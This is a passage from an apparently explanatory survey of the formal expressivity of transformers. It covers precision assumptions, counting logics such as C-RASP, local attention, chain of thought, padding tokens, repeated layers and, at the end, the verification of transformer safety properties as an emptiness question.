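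Li and Cotterell trained transformers on twelve languages, five inside the fragment and seven outside it. The models had five layers, vectors of length 64, strict masking, no position encodings and 32-bit numbers. The training strings had up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had 41 to 500. They did 15 runs per language (five random seeds at each of three learning rates) and counted a language as learned only if at least one run classified every test string correctly. The table shows nine of the languages.

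| Language | In the fragment? | Best accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts with b | yes | 100% | 99.4% |
| contains an a | yes | 100% | 88.8% |
| contains an a and, later, a b | yes | 100% | 98.3% |
| ends with b | no | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| contains an a immediately followed by b | no | 62.1% | 57.9% |
| repetitions of ab | no | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| balanced brackets, nested at most two deep | no | 83.4% | 64.2% |
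| some a's, then equally many b's | no | 83.3% | 53.6% |
| even number of b's | no | 52.1% | 50.6% |

The transformer reached 100% accuracy on all five languages inside the fragment and on none of the others. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, reached 100% on all twelve, so the training data were sufficient to learn the tasks.

The clearest comparison is between two languages that are mirror images. In the first, one symbol is forbidden before the first a and another is forbidden after it. In the second, the rule changes at the last a. The best transformer reached 100% on the first language and 90% on the second. When Li and Cotterell trained models to predict the next symbol, the best per-symbol accuracy was 100% on the first and 98.3% on the second. They then trained a linear classifier to read the automaton's current state from the network's internal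 vectors. The states were cleanly separated for the first language and mixed together for the second.

The experiments also covered standard, non-strict masking. If a string starts with bb, a model with this masking computes identical vectors at the first two positions, so it cannot distinguish the second b from the first. On the language "starts with bb", the best model with strict masking reached 100%, and the best with standard masking reached 95.8%.

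These results fit the theory well, but the theorem does not predict failure on strings this short. Any finite set of strings is definable in the fragment, because an automaton can keep track of the whole string so far. So for each of the twelve languages, some fixed-precision transformer, perhaps a very large one, classifies every string of up to 500 symbols correctly. The attention weights did not vanish either, since 500 is far below the attention span of 32-bit numbers. The experiments show what a small network learns from short examples, and the theorem does not explain why the languages it learns should be the ones definable in the fragment.

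### What local windows add

Many models combine ordinary (global) attention with local attention, in which a position can attend only to the k positions before it. The usual reason for adding local attention is to save computation. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that adding it also allows fixed-precision transformers to recognize more languages.

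A window of one position adds the operator "at the previous position", and a window of k positions adds "at one of the previous k positions". These results also assume strict masking and no position encodings.

| Attention heads | Operators | Can recognize | Cannot recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| global only | earlier | starts with a | ends with a |
| local only, window of 1 | previous | ends with a | starts with a |
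| both | earlier, previous | repetitions of ab | balanced brackets nested up to two deep |

With local heads alone, a transformer's answer depends only on a limited number of symbols at the end of the string. With both kinds of head, it can recognize every language defined by which short blocks of symbols occur in a string and how the string begins and ends. It is still less expressive than full LTL, which can define the language of balanced brackets nested up to any fixed depth.

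A window of one is the most expressive. In a larger window, softmax cannot distinguish which of the k positions a match came from, and a model with a window of two cannot even recognize strings that end with "a". However, replacing one head with a window of k by heads with a window of one may take up to k layers. The difference in expressiveness also disappears if position encodings include each position's number modulo k, because a head can then pick out the previous position within the larger window.

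In experiments with the same string lengths as before, models that combined global heads with a window of one had perfect accuracy up to length 500 on all six test languages in their class. The best model with only global heads reached 67.1% on "ends with a". Its best accuracy fell to 52% with sinusoidal encodings and to 57% with rotary ones, which make attention scores depend on distance.

The results on brackets nested up to two deep are less clear. No model should be able to learn this language perfectly, but one global-only model made no mistakes on test strings up to length 320. The test may have been too easy, since local-only models with a window of four reached 99.6% even though five layers of such heads have access to only the last 20 symbols. Nearly all the invalid strings must therefore have been recognizable from their endings.

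Li and Cotterell also trained language models with the GPT-2 small architecture on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Replacing half the global heads with heads with a window of one lowered perplexity by 69.7, 15.2 and 11.5 points under three position encodings. They describe this as a small-scale sanity check. Deployed models usually use windows of hundreds or thousands of tokens, for which the theory predicts a smaller benefit.

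### Looser bounds under other assumptions

An earlier paper, *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023), describes unmasked transformers with a counting logic called FOC[+; MOD]. Its formulas can count the positions that have some property, and can add and compare these counts. For example, the formula "there is a number x such that exactly x positions hold a 0 and exactly x positions hold a 1" defines the strings with equally many 0s and 1s. A formula can refer to a position's place in the string only by its number modulo some constant.

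Chiang and colleagues prove that this logic can define every language that a fixed-precision softmax transformer recognizes, if the transformer has no masking and uses sinusoidal encodings with rational frequencies. Conversely, transformers with arbitrary precision can recognize every language the logic defines. The logic is strictly weaker than TC0. For example, a formula that uses only remainders modulo 2 cannot distinguish position 1 from position 3, so it gives the same result for 0011 and 1001, which differ only in that the symbols at those positions are swapped. For the same reason, no formula can define the strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s, or "starts with a", which a masked transformer recognizes easily. This logic is therefore not an upper bound for the masked transformers of Li and Cotterell, for which the best previous bound was the counting language C-RASP.

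The two results also differ in when rounding happens. Chiang and colleagues assume that the model computes averages over positions exactly before rounding them. Suppose a head computes the exact share of 1s in a string and rounds it down to a multiple of 1/8. The result is at least 4/8 exactly when at least half the symbols are 1s, no matter how long the string is, so three bits after the binary point are enough to decide a majority. If the model also rounds the attention weights and every intermediate sum, as in the theorem of Li and Cotterell, it cannot decide a majority for strings of every length with a fixed number of bits. A guarantee based on either theorem therefore has to specify the rounding as well as the number of bits.

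The length of the vectors matters too. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a constant number of bits per number stay within AC0 even if their vectors grow polynomially with the input length. With vectors that long, these transformers can recognize every language in AC0, including palindromes. The match with "at some earlier position" holds only for vectors of fixed length.

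## What can a transformer count when precision grows with the input?

If every number in a softmax transformer has a fixed number of bits, one symbol's effect on an average is lost to rounding when the input is long enough, so the transformer cannot decide a majority on strings of every length. Log precision removes this obstacle by letting the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. In an input of n symbols, changing one symbol can change the fraction of symbols of a given kind by 1/n, and about log₂ n bits are enough to distinguish k/n from (k + 1)/n, or about 20 bits for a million symbols.

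*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) argues that log precision is the better model of practice because real inputs are usually far shorter than the attention span of the number format, which lets real models average over their whole input. The paper mentions 8-bit floating point as an exception, with an estimated span of about 2,048 tokens.

### Why a threshold circuit can simulate a layer

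As with hard attention, a circuit can use a table to look up any function of one or two numbers of logarithmic length, so it needs no majority gates for multiplication, division or the exponential.

A sum over n positions depends on n numbers at once, which is too many for a lookup table. If the numbers are whole and none exceeds n^c, the circuit can give each number n^c wires and put a 1 on as many of them as the number's value. It then tests in parallel, for every k, whether at least k wires in total carry a 1. Each test takes one gate, which can be a majority gate with some constant inputs. The sum is the largest k for which the test succeeds.

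To simulate an attention head, the circuit looks up the exponential of each score to get the weights, sums the weights and the weighted values, and looks up the quotient of the two sums. Each step has constant depth and the transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the whole circuit has constant depth.

The circuits must also be uniform. Merrill and Sabharwal replace each operation in the transformer with a block of gates and pad all blocks to the same size, a power of two. A machine can then compute which operation a gate belongs to by deleting the last few binary digits of the gate's number, which takes logarithmic time.

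Log-precision transformers therefore recognize only languages in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. Since this class matches first-order logic with majority quantifiers, every such transformer has a sentence in that logic that gives the same answer on every input. As an example of the logic, write M i for "for at least half of all positions i". The sentence

M i a(i) ∧ M j b(j) ∧ ¬∃k ∃l ( a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k )

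defines the strings of a's followed by equally many b's. It is true of aaaabbbb but false of aaabbbbb, where only three of the eight positions hold an a.

### Does more precision help?

Lena Strobl's *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) extended a uniform TC0 bound to average-hard attention, but only for numbers whose length grows logarithmically with the input length. This left open whether transformers with exact arithmetic could exceed the bound. Chiang's *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that they mostly cannot.

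Chiang's proof for average hard attention uses no rounding, provided the weights are rational and there is no layer normalization. It represents each number as a fraction of two integers. Adding n fractions requires a common denominator, which can make the integers n times as long. After L layers, the numbers may have on the order of n^L times as many bits as the position encodings. This factor is polynomial in n because L is fixed. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide integers of that length.

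Softmax also requires exponentials, and a lookup table of them would be too large for numbers this long. Chiang writes x as k · log 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between 0 and log 2 (the natural logarithm, about 0.69). Then exp(x) = 2^k · exp(r). Multiplying by 2^k only shifts binary digits, and the circuit approximates exp(r) with the first terms of its Taylor series, 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …. The number of terms needed grows in proportion to the number of correct digits wanted. The TC0 bound therefore holds for softmax transformers with polynomially many bits per number. It also holds for exact softmax transformers unless the output comes closer to the decision threshold than 2^(−q(n)) for every polynomial q. Chiang concedes that such precision is far beyond anything practical, but the result means that adding bits to a chip's number format will not let a transformer compute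 anything outside TC0.

### A ceiling, not a match

These theorems are upper bounds, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of their logic correspond to no transformer. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with average hard attention can recognize every language in uniform TC0 when given padding tokens, which are extra tokens without content that provide more positions to compute in.

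For regular languages, the TC0 upper bound is nearly tight even without padding. Every regular language is either NC1-complete, like the S5 word problem, or in ACC0, which is AC0 plus gates that count modulo a fixed number. Chiang points out that average-hard attention transformers with suitable position encodings recognize all regular languages in ACC0, including PARITY, but no NC1-complete ones unless TC0 = NC1.

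The TC0 upper bound gives fairly weak impossibility guarantees, because TC0 includes multiplication and division of n-bit integers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a log-precision transformer's answer on any input is one binary digit of a quotient a/b, where first-order formulas define a, b and the digit's position from the input.

Some tasks are beyond these transformers. One of Chiang's examples involves a Boolean formula without variables, such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1). A transformer can check that the formula's brackets match, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, it cannot work out whether the formula is true, because that task is NC1-complete. Merrill and Sabharwal note that, without any unproved assumption, no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s, which is the number of ways to choose 1s so that every row and every column contains exactly one chosen 1.

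### C-RASP, a language for counting

To prove a lower bound, Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, introduce the programming language C-RASP, along with an equivalent logic, Kt[#]. Like a B-RASP program, a C-RASP program adds one row at a time, with one entry per position, but a row may hold whole numbers as well as bits. The basic operations are:

```
Rows of bits                     Rows of numbers
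P(i) := a(i)                     C(i) := # [ j ≤ i ] P(j)
P(i) := ¬P1(i)                   C(i) := C1(i) + C2(i)
P(i) := P1(i) ∧ P2(i)            C(i) := C1(i) − C2(i)
P(i) := C1(i) ≤ C2(i)            C(i) := 1
```

Only the operation at the top right moves information between positions. It counts the positions where P is true, up to and including i. Yang and Chiang also allow minimum, maximum and "if P then C1, otherwise C2", which make programs shorter but do not add expressive power. The last row must consist of bits and determines acceptance as in B-RASP.

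Their program for balanced brackets (Dyck-1) has seven lines:

```
opened(i)     := # [ j ≤ i ] left(j)
closed(i)     := # [ j ≤ i ] right(j)
violation(i)  := opened(i) < closed(i)
violations(i) := # [ j ≤ i ] violation(j)
matched(i)    := violations(i) = 0
balanced(i)   := opened(i) = closed(i)
out(i)        := matched(i) ∧ balanced(i)
```

The table shows its rows for one balanced and one unbalanced string.

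| Row | ( ) | ) ( |
|---|---|---|
| opened | 1 2 2 2 3 3 | 1 1 1 2 2 3 |
| closed | 0 0 1 2 2 3 | 0 1 2 2 3 3 |
| violation | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 |
| violations | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 2 2 |
| matched | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| balanced | 0 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| out | 0 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 |

Both strings have three opening and three closing brackets, so "balanced" is 1 at the end of both. The program rejects the second string because the closing brackets read so far outnumber the opening ones at positions 3 and 5. The earlier 1s in the output row mark shorter balanced strings, (()) in the first case and () in the second.

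Counting can also check order. To recognize strings of a's followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's, a C-RASP program marks every a that has a b or c before it and every b that has a c before it. It accepts if there are no marks and the three totals are equal. No context-free grammar can define this language. However, Yang and Chiang suspect that C-RASP cannot define the set of strings that contain two a's in a row, which is easy to define in LTL.

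### Compiling counts into attention

Attention computes averages rather than the counts used in C-RASP. Yang and Chiang put a start symbol before the string and let a head attend equally to every position up to i. There are i + 1 such positions, including the start symbol, so the head computes C(i)/(i + 1) instead of the count C(i).

The transformer can compare counts without undoing the division, because all counts at position i have the same denominator, i + 1. At position 3 of the string `())()(`, one bracket has opened and two have closed. The heads compute 1/4 and 2/4, and the feed-forward network marks a violation because the second fraction is larger. A second-layer head then averages the violation marks. At position 6, the end of the string, the average is 2/7, which is above zero, so the transformer rejects.

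Two counts can differ by only 1, in which case their fractions differ by only 1/(i + 1). The construction uses layer normalization to turn such small differences into truth values. The vector stores each value alongside its negative, so its mean is zero and normalization only rescales it.

A program in which counting operations are nested k deep needs at most k layers, so two layers are enough for the brackets program. The 2026 paper *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* puts the necessary vector length at twice the number of rows plus a constant. That is about 18 entries plus a constant for the brackets program and its two rows of input symbols. The compiled transformer uses standard softmax attention with causal masking and has no position encodings. If its arithmetic is exact, it works on strings of any length.

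### An exact match when only the sums are precise

Yang and Chiang also translated fixed-precision transformers into C-RASP, which placed the language's expressive power between that of fixed-precision and arbitrary-precision transformers. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) found an intermediate transformer model that matches C-RASP exactly. They round every number to a fixed number of bits except the two sums inside attention (the weighted sum of the values and the sum of the weights), and round only the quotient of those sums. The sums grow with the input, so they need logarithmically many bits, whereas the wider format that real chips often use for sums has a fixed size.

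Such a transformer can be turned into a C-RASP program because the vectors between its layers can take only finitely many values. For a given query, the weighted sum in a head is therefore a sum over the possible vectors v, where each term is a constant times the number of positions that hold v. The sum of the weights has the same form. The first sum divided by the second is at least some threshold t exactly when the first is at least t times the second, and C-RASP can make that comparison between counts.

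*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) separates the precision used inside attention, where the sums are computed, from the precision used outside it. If both are fixed, the transformer matches only a "positive" fragment of C-RASP, which has the same power as LTL with the operator "at some earlier position". If precision inside attention can grow logarithmically with input length, the transformer matches all of C-RASP and can compare counts of any size.

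### Each layer adds something

In this match, k layers correspond to k levels of nested counting. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang use this to prove that each additional layer lets these transformers recognize more languages. Their test languages consist of strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, aabbba has three blocks. Transformers with k + 1 layers can recognize the language of strings with exactly k + 1 blocks, but those with k layers cannot.

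The proof represents a string as a path on a grid, with one step to the right for each a and one step up for each b. An innermost comparison, such as "at most twice as many a's as b's so far", divides the grid along a straight line. A program has only finitely many such lines, so a large enough grid contains a big rectangle that none of them crosses. Inside the rectangle, every innermost comparison is constant. Fixing how the path enters and leaves the rectangle lets constants replace these comparisons, which removes one level of counting.

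Repeating this leaves a program with a single level, which depends only on totals and cannot detect the order of the symbols within the last rectangle. That order can still change the number of blocks. If the path enters the rectangle after ab and leaves before a final a, filling the gap with ba gives abbaa, which has three blocks, while filling it with ab gives ababa, which has five. (In the actual proof, the fixed parts are much longer.) A variant of the result, with different test languages, holds for sinusoidal and rotary position encodings and for ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

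Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang trained transformers with one to ten layers to predict which symbols could come next. The theory predicts that k layers are enough for k + 2 blocks in this slightly easier task, but not for k + 3. Training strings had 201 to 250 symbols, and test strings had up to 400. One-layer models reached 100% accuracy on three blocks and 22% on four. Four-layer models reached 100% on six blocks and 49% on seven. The deepest models fit the theory less well. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but the ten-layer models reached only 62%.

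### Multiplying counts

C-RASP can add and compare counts but cannot multiply them. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher et al., 2025) shows that transformers with exact arithmetic can multiply counts. The transformers it studies use average hard attention without masking or position encodings, so only the symbol counts matter. They recognize exactly the languages defined by Boolean combinations of polynomial inequalities in those counts. An example is the set of strings in which the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's.

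The transformer multiplies by averaging repeatedly. For a string with two a's, three b's and an end marker, six positions in all, the first layer computes the share of a's, 2/6, at every position. A feed-forward network then computes ReLU(y − (1 − v)), where y is the share and v is 1 at a b and 0 otherwise. This keeps the share at positions that hold a b and replaces it with zero elsewhere. The second layer averages the result over all six positions and gets (3 × 2/6)/6 = 6/36, the product of the two counts divided by 6². A polynomial of degree d takes at most d layers. To give all terms the same denominator, the construction multiplies the lower-degree terms by the number of end markers, which is always 1.

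For the converse, Sälzer and colleagues observe that without position information, all positions with the same symbol hold the same vector. For each symbol, a head therefore attends to either all of its occurrences or none. This leaves finitely many cases for the attention heads and the ReLU units. In each case, every vector entry is a quotient of polynomials in the symbol counts, so the conditions for acceptance become polynomial inequalities.

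These transformers therefore cannot recognize PARITY. On strings that contain only one kind of symbol, each inequality involves a single variable, and its truth value stops changing once the string is long enough, but the length keeps alternating between even and odd.

The multiplication uses only heads that attend equally to all positions. Softmax and average hard attention are identical for such heads, so unmasked softmax transformers can also compute these polynomials. Log precision is enough, but the transformer model that matches C-RASP cannot do this because it rounds the share of a's to a fixed number of bits before the second layer can use it. A proof that C-RASP cannot express a task therefore does not rule out the task for every softmax transformer. The construction does not carry over directly to models that generate text, since it needs the same share at every position and causal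 masking gives each position a different one. The extra power is also why no algorithm can decide whether a given transformer of this kind accepts any input.

Sälzer and colleagues also trained softmax transformers to decide whether the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on strings of up to 500 symbols and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000. They conclude that real transformers can learn counting properties beyond C-RASP. These results are weak evidence for the higher powers. When k is 5, any of these strings with at least four a's meets the condition, because 4⁵ = 1,024, so a model could classify most strings correctly by counting a's only up to four.

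### Summary of the matches and bounds

The table lists the main results for a single forward pass without padding tokens. "Earlier" means the operator "at some earlier position". None of the exact matches covers softmax attention with log precision throughout.

| Attention | Masking | Position encoding | Precision | Logic or class | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unique hard, ties to the nearest | strict causal | none | any | LTL (star-free languages) | exact |
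| unique hard, ties to the nearest | strict causal | sine and cosine, rational frequencies | any | regular languages in AC0 | exact |
| unique hard, ties to the farthest | strict causal | none | any | LTL with only "earlier" | exact |
| unique hard | none | suitable | arbitrary | first-order logic with order and unary predicates | lower bound |
| unique hard | none or causal | arbitrary | any | AC0 | upper bound |
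| softmax or average hard | strict causal | none | fixed | LTL with only "earlier" | exact |
| softmax | none | sine and cosine, rational frequencies | fixed, but averages exact before rounding | FOC[+; MOD] | upper bound |
| softmax | causal | none | fixed, but logarithmic for attention sums | C-RASP | exact, layer by layer |
| softmax | causal | none | arbitrary | C-RASP | lower bound |
| average hard | none | none | exact fractions | polynomial inequalities in symbol counts | exact |
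| softmax | none or causal | easy to compute | logarithmic or polynomial | uniform TC0 (first-order logic with majority) | upper bound |
| average hard, no layer normalization | none or causal | easy to compute | exact fractions | uniform TC0 | upper bound |

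## How do chain of thought, padding tokens and repeated layers change the limits?

The upper bounds described so far apply to a single forward pass. A model that generates text runs one pass per token and adds each new token to its input, so it can compute things that no single pass can. Researchers call the tokens it generates before its answer a chain of thought.

In a model with 80 layers, layer 5 at one position can read what layer 4 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 6 computed there. Every path inside the network therefore ends after at most 80 layers, however many positions it crosses. Information returns to the first layer only when the model writes a token, which becomes the input at the next position. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth to zero. An 80-layer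 model that writes 1,000 tokens can run a computation about 80,000 layers long, although each token carries less than 16 bits of information with a vocabulary of 50,000.

### The five-object shuffle

The S5 word problem asks whether a sequence of rearrangements returns five objects to their starting order. Let s swap the first two objects, and let r move the first object to the end. Starting from ABCDE, the input srsrsrsr gives:

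| Symbol | s | r | s | r | s | r | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New order | BACDE | ACDEB | CADEB | ADEBC | DAEBC | AEBCD | EABCD | ABCDE |

The answer is yes.

A model that answers in one pass has to combine all the rearrangements at once. Their order matters, so counting the s's and r's is not enough. For example, s followed by r turns ABCDE into ACDEB, while r followed by s turns it into CBDEA. The obvious parallel method is to combine neighbors in pairs. "s, then r" becomes a single rearrangement that moves the second object to the end, and the results are paired in the same way until one rearrangement remains. Eight symbols take three rounds of pairing and a million take 20, so a network with a fixed number of layers cannot use this method on sufficiently long inputs. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no other method lets such a network handle all lengths either.

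With chain of thought, the model writes the second row of the table, representing each of the 120 possible orders with its own token. Each pass then applies one rearrangement to one order, and a feed-forward network can store all 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases.

The model still has to find the right input symbol at each step. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses layer normalization for this. Attention computes a count k only as a fraction, such as k/i at position i, but scaling the vector (k/i, 1/i, −k/i, −1/i) to length one gives a result that depends only on k. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if their counts are equal and smaller otherwise, so a head can find the position with the matching number. The gap between a match and the next number shrinks quickly as k grows. At k = 1,000 it is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the construction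 relies on average hard attention and log precision.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is chance for five objects, even when the training data labeled every position with the correct intermediate order but the model could not read those orders as input. Models with chain of thought solved the task, so the extra labels alone do not explain the improvement.

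### How the number of written tokens matters

The table shows how the limits change as the number of written tokens grows with the input length n. "Logarithmic" precision here means logarithmic in the combined length of the input and the written tokens.

| Written tokens | Precision | What the model can recognize | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| about log n | fixed | only languages in AC0 | upper bound |
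| about log n | logarithmic | only languages in TC0 | upper bound |
| about n | logarithmic | all regular languages, and everything a Turing machine can decide in linear time | lower bound |
| polynomial in n | logarithmic | P | exact |
| polynomial in n | fixed, with vectors of length about log n | P/poly | exact |
| unlimited | logarithmic | everything a Turing machine can recognize | exact |

The circuit bounds for a single pass still hold when a model writes a logarithmic number of tokens. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens and has two choices for each. There are about a million possible chains, and a circuit can test them all in parallel by checking whether each token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. Log n tokens allow only polynomially many chains, so the circuit keeps polynomial size and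 constant depth. Li and colleagues use this argument for both upper bounds, although their proof for log precision covers only fixed-point numbers.

With about n tokens, the method for the shuffle works for every finite automaton, and so for every regular language. Merrill and Sabharwal extend it to Turing machines, using one token per machine step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and how its heads moved. To read a tape, the model adds up the head's past moves to find its position, then attends to the latest token written when the head was there.

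In the other direction, a Turing machine can use roughly n² steps to simulate a transformer that writes n tokens, because the transformer attends to the whole preceding sequence at each pass. Transformers with linearly many tokens therefore lie between linear and quadratic time. With polynomially many tokens, this gap disappears because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so the transformers match P exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. Their lower bounds assume average hard attention, strict causal masking and a layer normalization that can act on a selected part of the vector.

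Li and colleagues obtain P/poly, the class of languages with polynomial-size circuits, by having the model compute one gate per token. The position encodings specify the type of the next gate and where to find its inputs. P/poly has no uniformity requirement, so it contains some undecidable languages.

Early proofs that transformers with unlimited tokens are Turing-complete assumed hard attention and arbitrary precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof for softmax attention with log precision. The only impossibility guarantees that apply to such a system are those that apply to every computer.

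Once the number of chain-of-thought tokens is at least linear in the input length, allowing slightly more always lets transformers solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, on inputs of length n, transformers with n^1.01 tokens can solve problems that no transformer can solve with a constant multiple of n tokens. The proof uses a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Translating between transformers and Turing machines adds so much overhead that the theorem alone only separates t tokens from t⁹. The proof closes this gap by lengthening the inputs with filler symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input length.

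The result does not depend on an unproved conjecture, but it does not identify a natural task that needs the extra tokens. Similar reasoning shows that polynomially many tokens are more powerful than none, because a Turing machine can simulate a single log-precision pass in roughly n² steps and some problems in P take longer. The shuffle is not one of them, since an automaton solves it in linear time.

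### Padding tokens

Because padding tokens are blank, the model can process all of them in parallel, and the longest path through the network stays the same.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that log-precision transformers with average hard attention match uniform TC0 when given polynomially many padding tokens, which serve as scratch space for evaluating a logical formula. For instance, the first-order formula for "every b comes right after an a" has three variables, x, y and z. In a string of five symbols, these can be assigned positions in 5³ = 125 ways, and each assignment gets its own padding token. The token for x = 3, y = 2, z = 5 looks up the symbols at those positions and evaluates comparisons such as y < z. To evaluate "there is a z", it attends equally to the five tokens with the same x and y and checks whether the inner formula is true at any of them.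 For a majority quantifier, it checks whether the inner formula is true for at least half of them.

Each level of nesting in the formula takes one layer. The number of tokens grows much faster. A formula with three variables requires a billion tokens for an input of 1,000 symbols.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use padding tokens to represent the gates and wires of a circuit instead. With softmax attention and vectors of logarithmic length, their padded transformers compute exactly the functions in AC0 at fixed precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision. They also prove that fixed-precision transformers without padding compute only some of the functions in AC0, if the weights may be chosen freely for each input length. This is because circuits whose size is bounded by a single fixed power of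 the input length can simulate all of these unpadded transformers, while some functions in AC0 need larger circuits.

Padding does not help with the shuffle unless TC0 equals NC1. In this respect it is much weaker than chain of thought, even though both make the sequence longer.

### Repeated layers

A model can also repeat the same block of layers more times on longer inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that repeating the block a number of times proportional to log n, where n is the input length, is enough to recognize any regular language. As in the shuffle example, the construction combines neighboring rearrangements in pairs, so each round halves the number left.

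If the layers may differ from one another, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to solve the shuffle for strings of up to n symbols. By this formula, an ordinary 32-layer transformer can handle up to 64 symbols, and an 80-layer one up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which do not follow from the formula. We can therefore infer little about what a deep model can do on an ordinary prompt from the theorem that a single pass cannot solve the shuffle for all lengths.

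Merrill and Sabharwal also trained models on a version of the shuffle that uses the 60 rearrangements made up of an even number of swaps. They measured the longest sequence on which the best model was at least 95% accurate. Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. According to their fitted curves, 24 layers were enough for about 310 symbols. Lengthening the vectors of a six-layer model from 128 to 1,024 entries raised the limit only from about 9 symbols to about 30.

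It also becomes possible to solve graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path leads from one node of a network to another. Each round doubles the length of the paths covered. For example, there is a path of at most eight steps from i to j if, for some node k, there are paths of at most four steps from i to k and from k to j. For 128 nodes, 32 layers are enough, but the method uses one padding token for every triple (i, k, j), or about 2.1 million tokens.

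So log n repetitions can solve the shuffle, while log n written tokens cannot unless TC0 equals NC1, because a token passes on much less information than a repetition. Each token has only a fixed number of possible values, so a circuit can try every chain of that length. A repetition passes on the vectors at all positions, which have far too many possible values to try.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that, for d ≥ 1, models with padding and layers repeated about (log n)^d times recognize exactly the languages in TC^d, which is defined like TC0 except that the circuits may have depth proportional to (log n)^d. The union of these classes over all d is NC, the set of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by some power of log n. Unless NC equals P, chain of thought can solve some problems that these models cannot, such as evaluating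 an arbitrary circuit given as input.

### Which design choices matter

For transformers without padding, small changes in attention or rounding often change which logic characterizes them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that polynomial padding removes most of this sensitivity, so that only depth and precision still affect expressivity. With fixed precision, padded transformers recognize the languages in AC0, or in AC^d if layers are repeated. Logarithmic precision changes these classes to TC0 and TC^d. Softmax and average hard attention give the same class, and neither longer vectors nor precision beyond logarithmic enlarges it.

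These results depend on two conditions. The length of the vectors times the number of bits per entry must grow at least as fast as log n, because telling n positions apart takes that many bits. The weights, the position encodings and the sharpness of the softmax may also depend on the input length, as long as a machine with logarithmic memory can compute them. The softmax results therefore describe a family of models, one for each input length, whereas a deployed model uses the same weights for every prompt. Svete and colleagues conjecture that without padding, models whose size grows this slowly cannot reach all of AC0 or TC0.

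### When feeding the output back adds nothing

A model with fixed precision, fixed-length vectors and no position encodings cannot tell all positions apart. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for the original transformer design, in which an encoder reads the whole input without masking and a decoder writes the output while attending to both the encoder's vectors and its own earlier tokens.

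The matching logic has one operator for the input, "at least k input positions satisfy φ" for a fixed k, and one for the output, "φ is true at some earlier output position". The proof assumes that softmax attention adds numbers in increasing order, so the order of the input does not affect rounding.

Ahvonen and colleagues count such a model as accepting an input if it ever writes a special accepting token. It can recognize exactly the star-free languages in which the order of the symbols does not matter, so membership depends only on how often each symbol occurs, counted up to some fixed limit. The model can recognize "exactly five a's" but not "more a's than b's". It also cannot recognize the shuffle or "no b comes before an a", because both depend on order, although a decoder-only model can recognize the second. The model recognizes the same languages if it answers immediately instead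 of writing tokens first.

Generating more tokens does not help because the output always either ends or loops. For a given input, the next token depends only on the last token and on which of finitely many properties have been true somewhere earlier in the output. This set of properties can grow but never shrink. Once it stops growing, the last token alone determines the next one, so the output repeats a cycle in which no token occurs twice, unless it ends first. Finitely many formulas about the input alone can therefore describe the whole output for every input. Ahvonen and colleagues note that, by a similar argument, decoder-only models under the same assumptions also end up in a loop.

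## How hard is it to prove a property of a given transformer?

Proving that a particular model never misbehaves requires analyzing its weights. The type of attention and the numerical precision determine whether an algorithm can do this for every model in a given class, and how much computation it needs.

### From a safety property to an emptiness question

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, give the example of a transformer that checks a data format. It should accept an input only if a value comes right after every key. Let Bad be the set of strings in which some key has no value after it, and let L(M) be the set of strings that the model M accepts. The model has the desired property exactly if

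L(M) ∩ Bad = ∅,

that is, if the two sets have no string in common.

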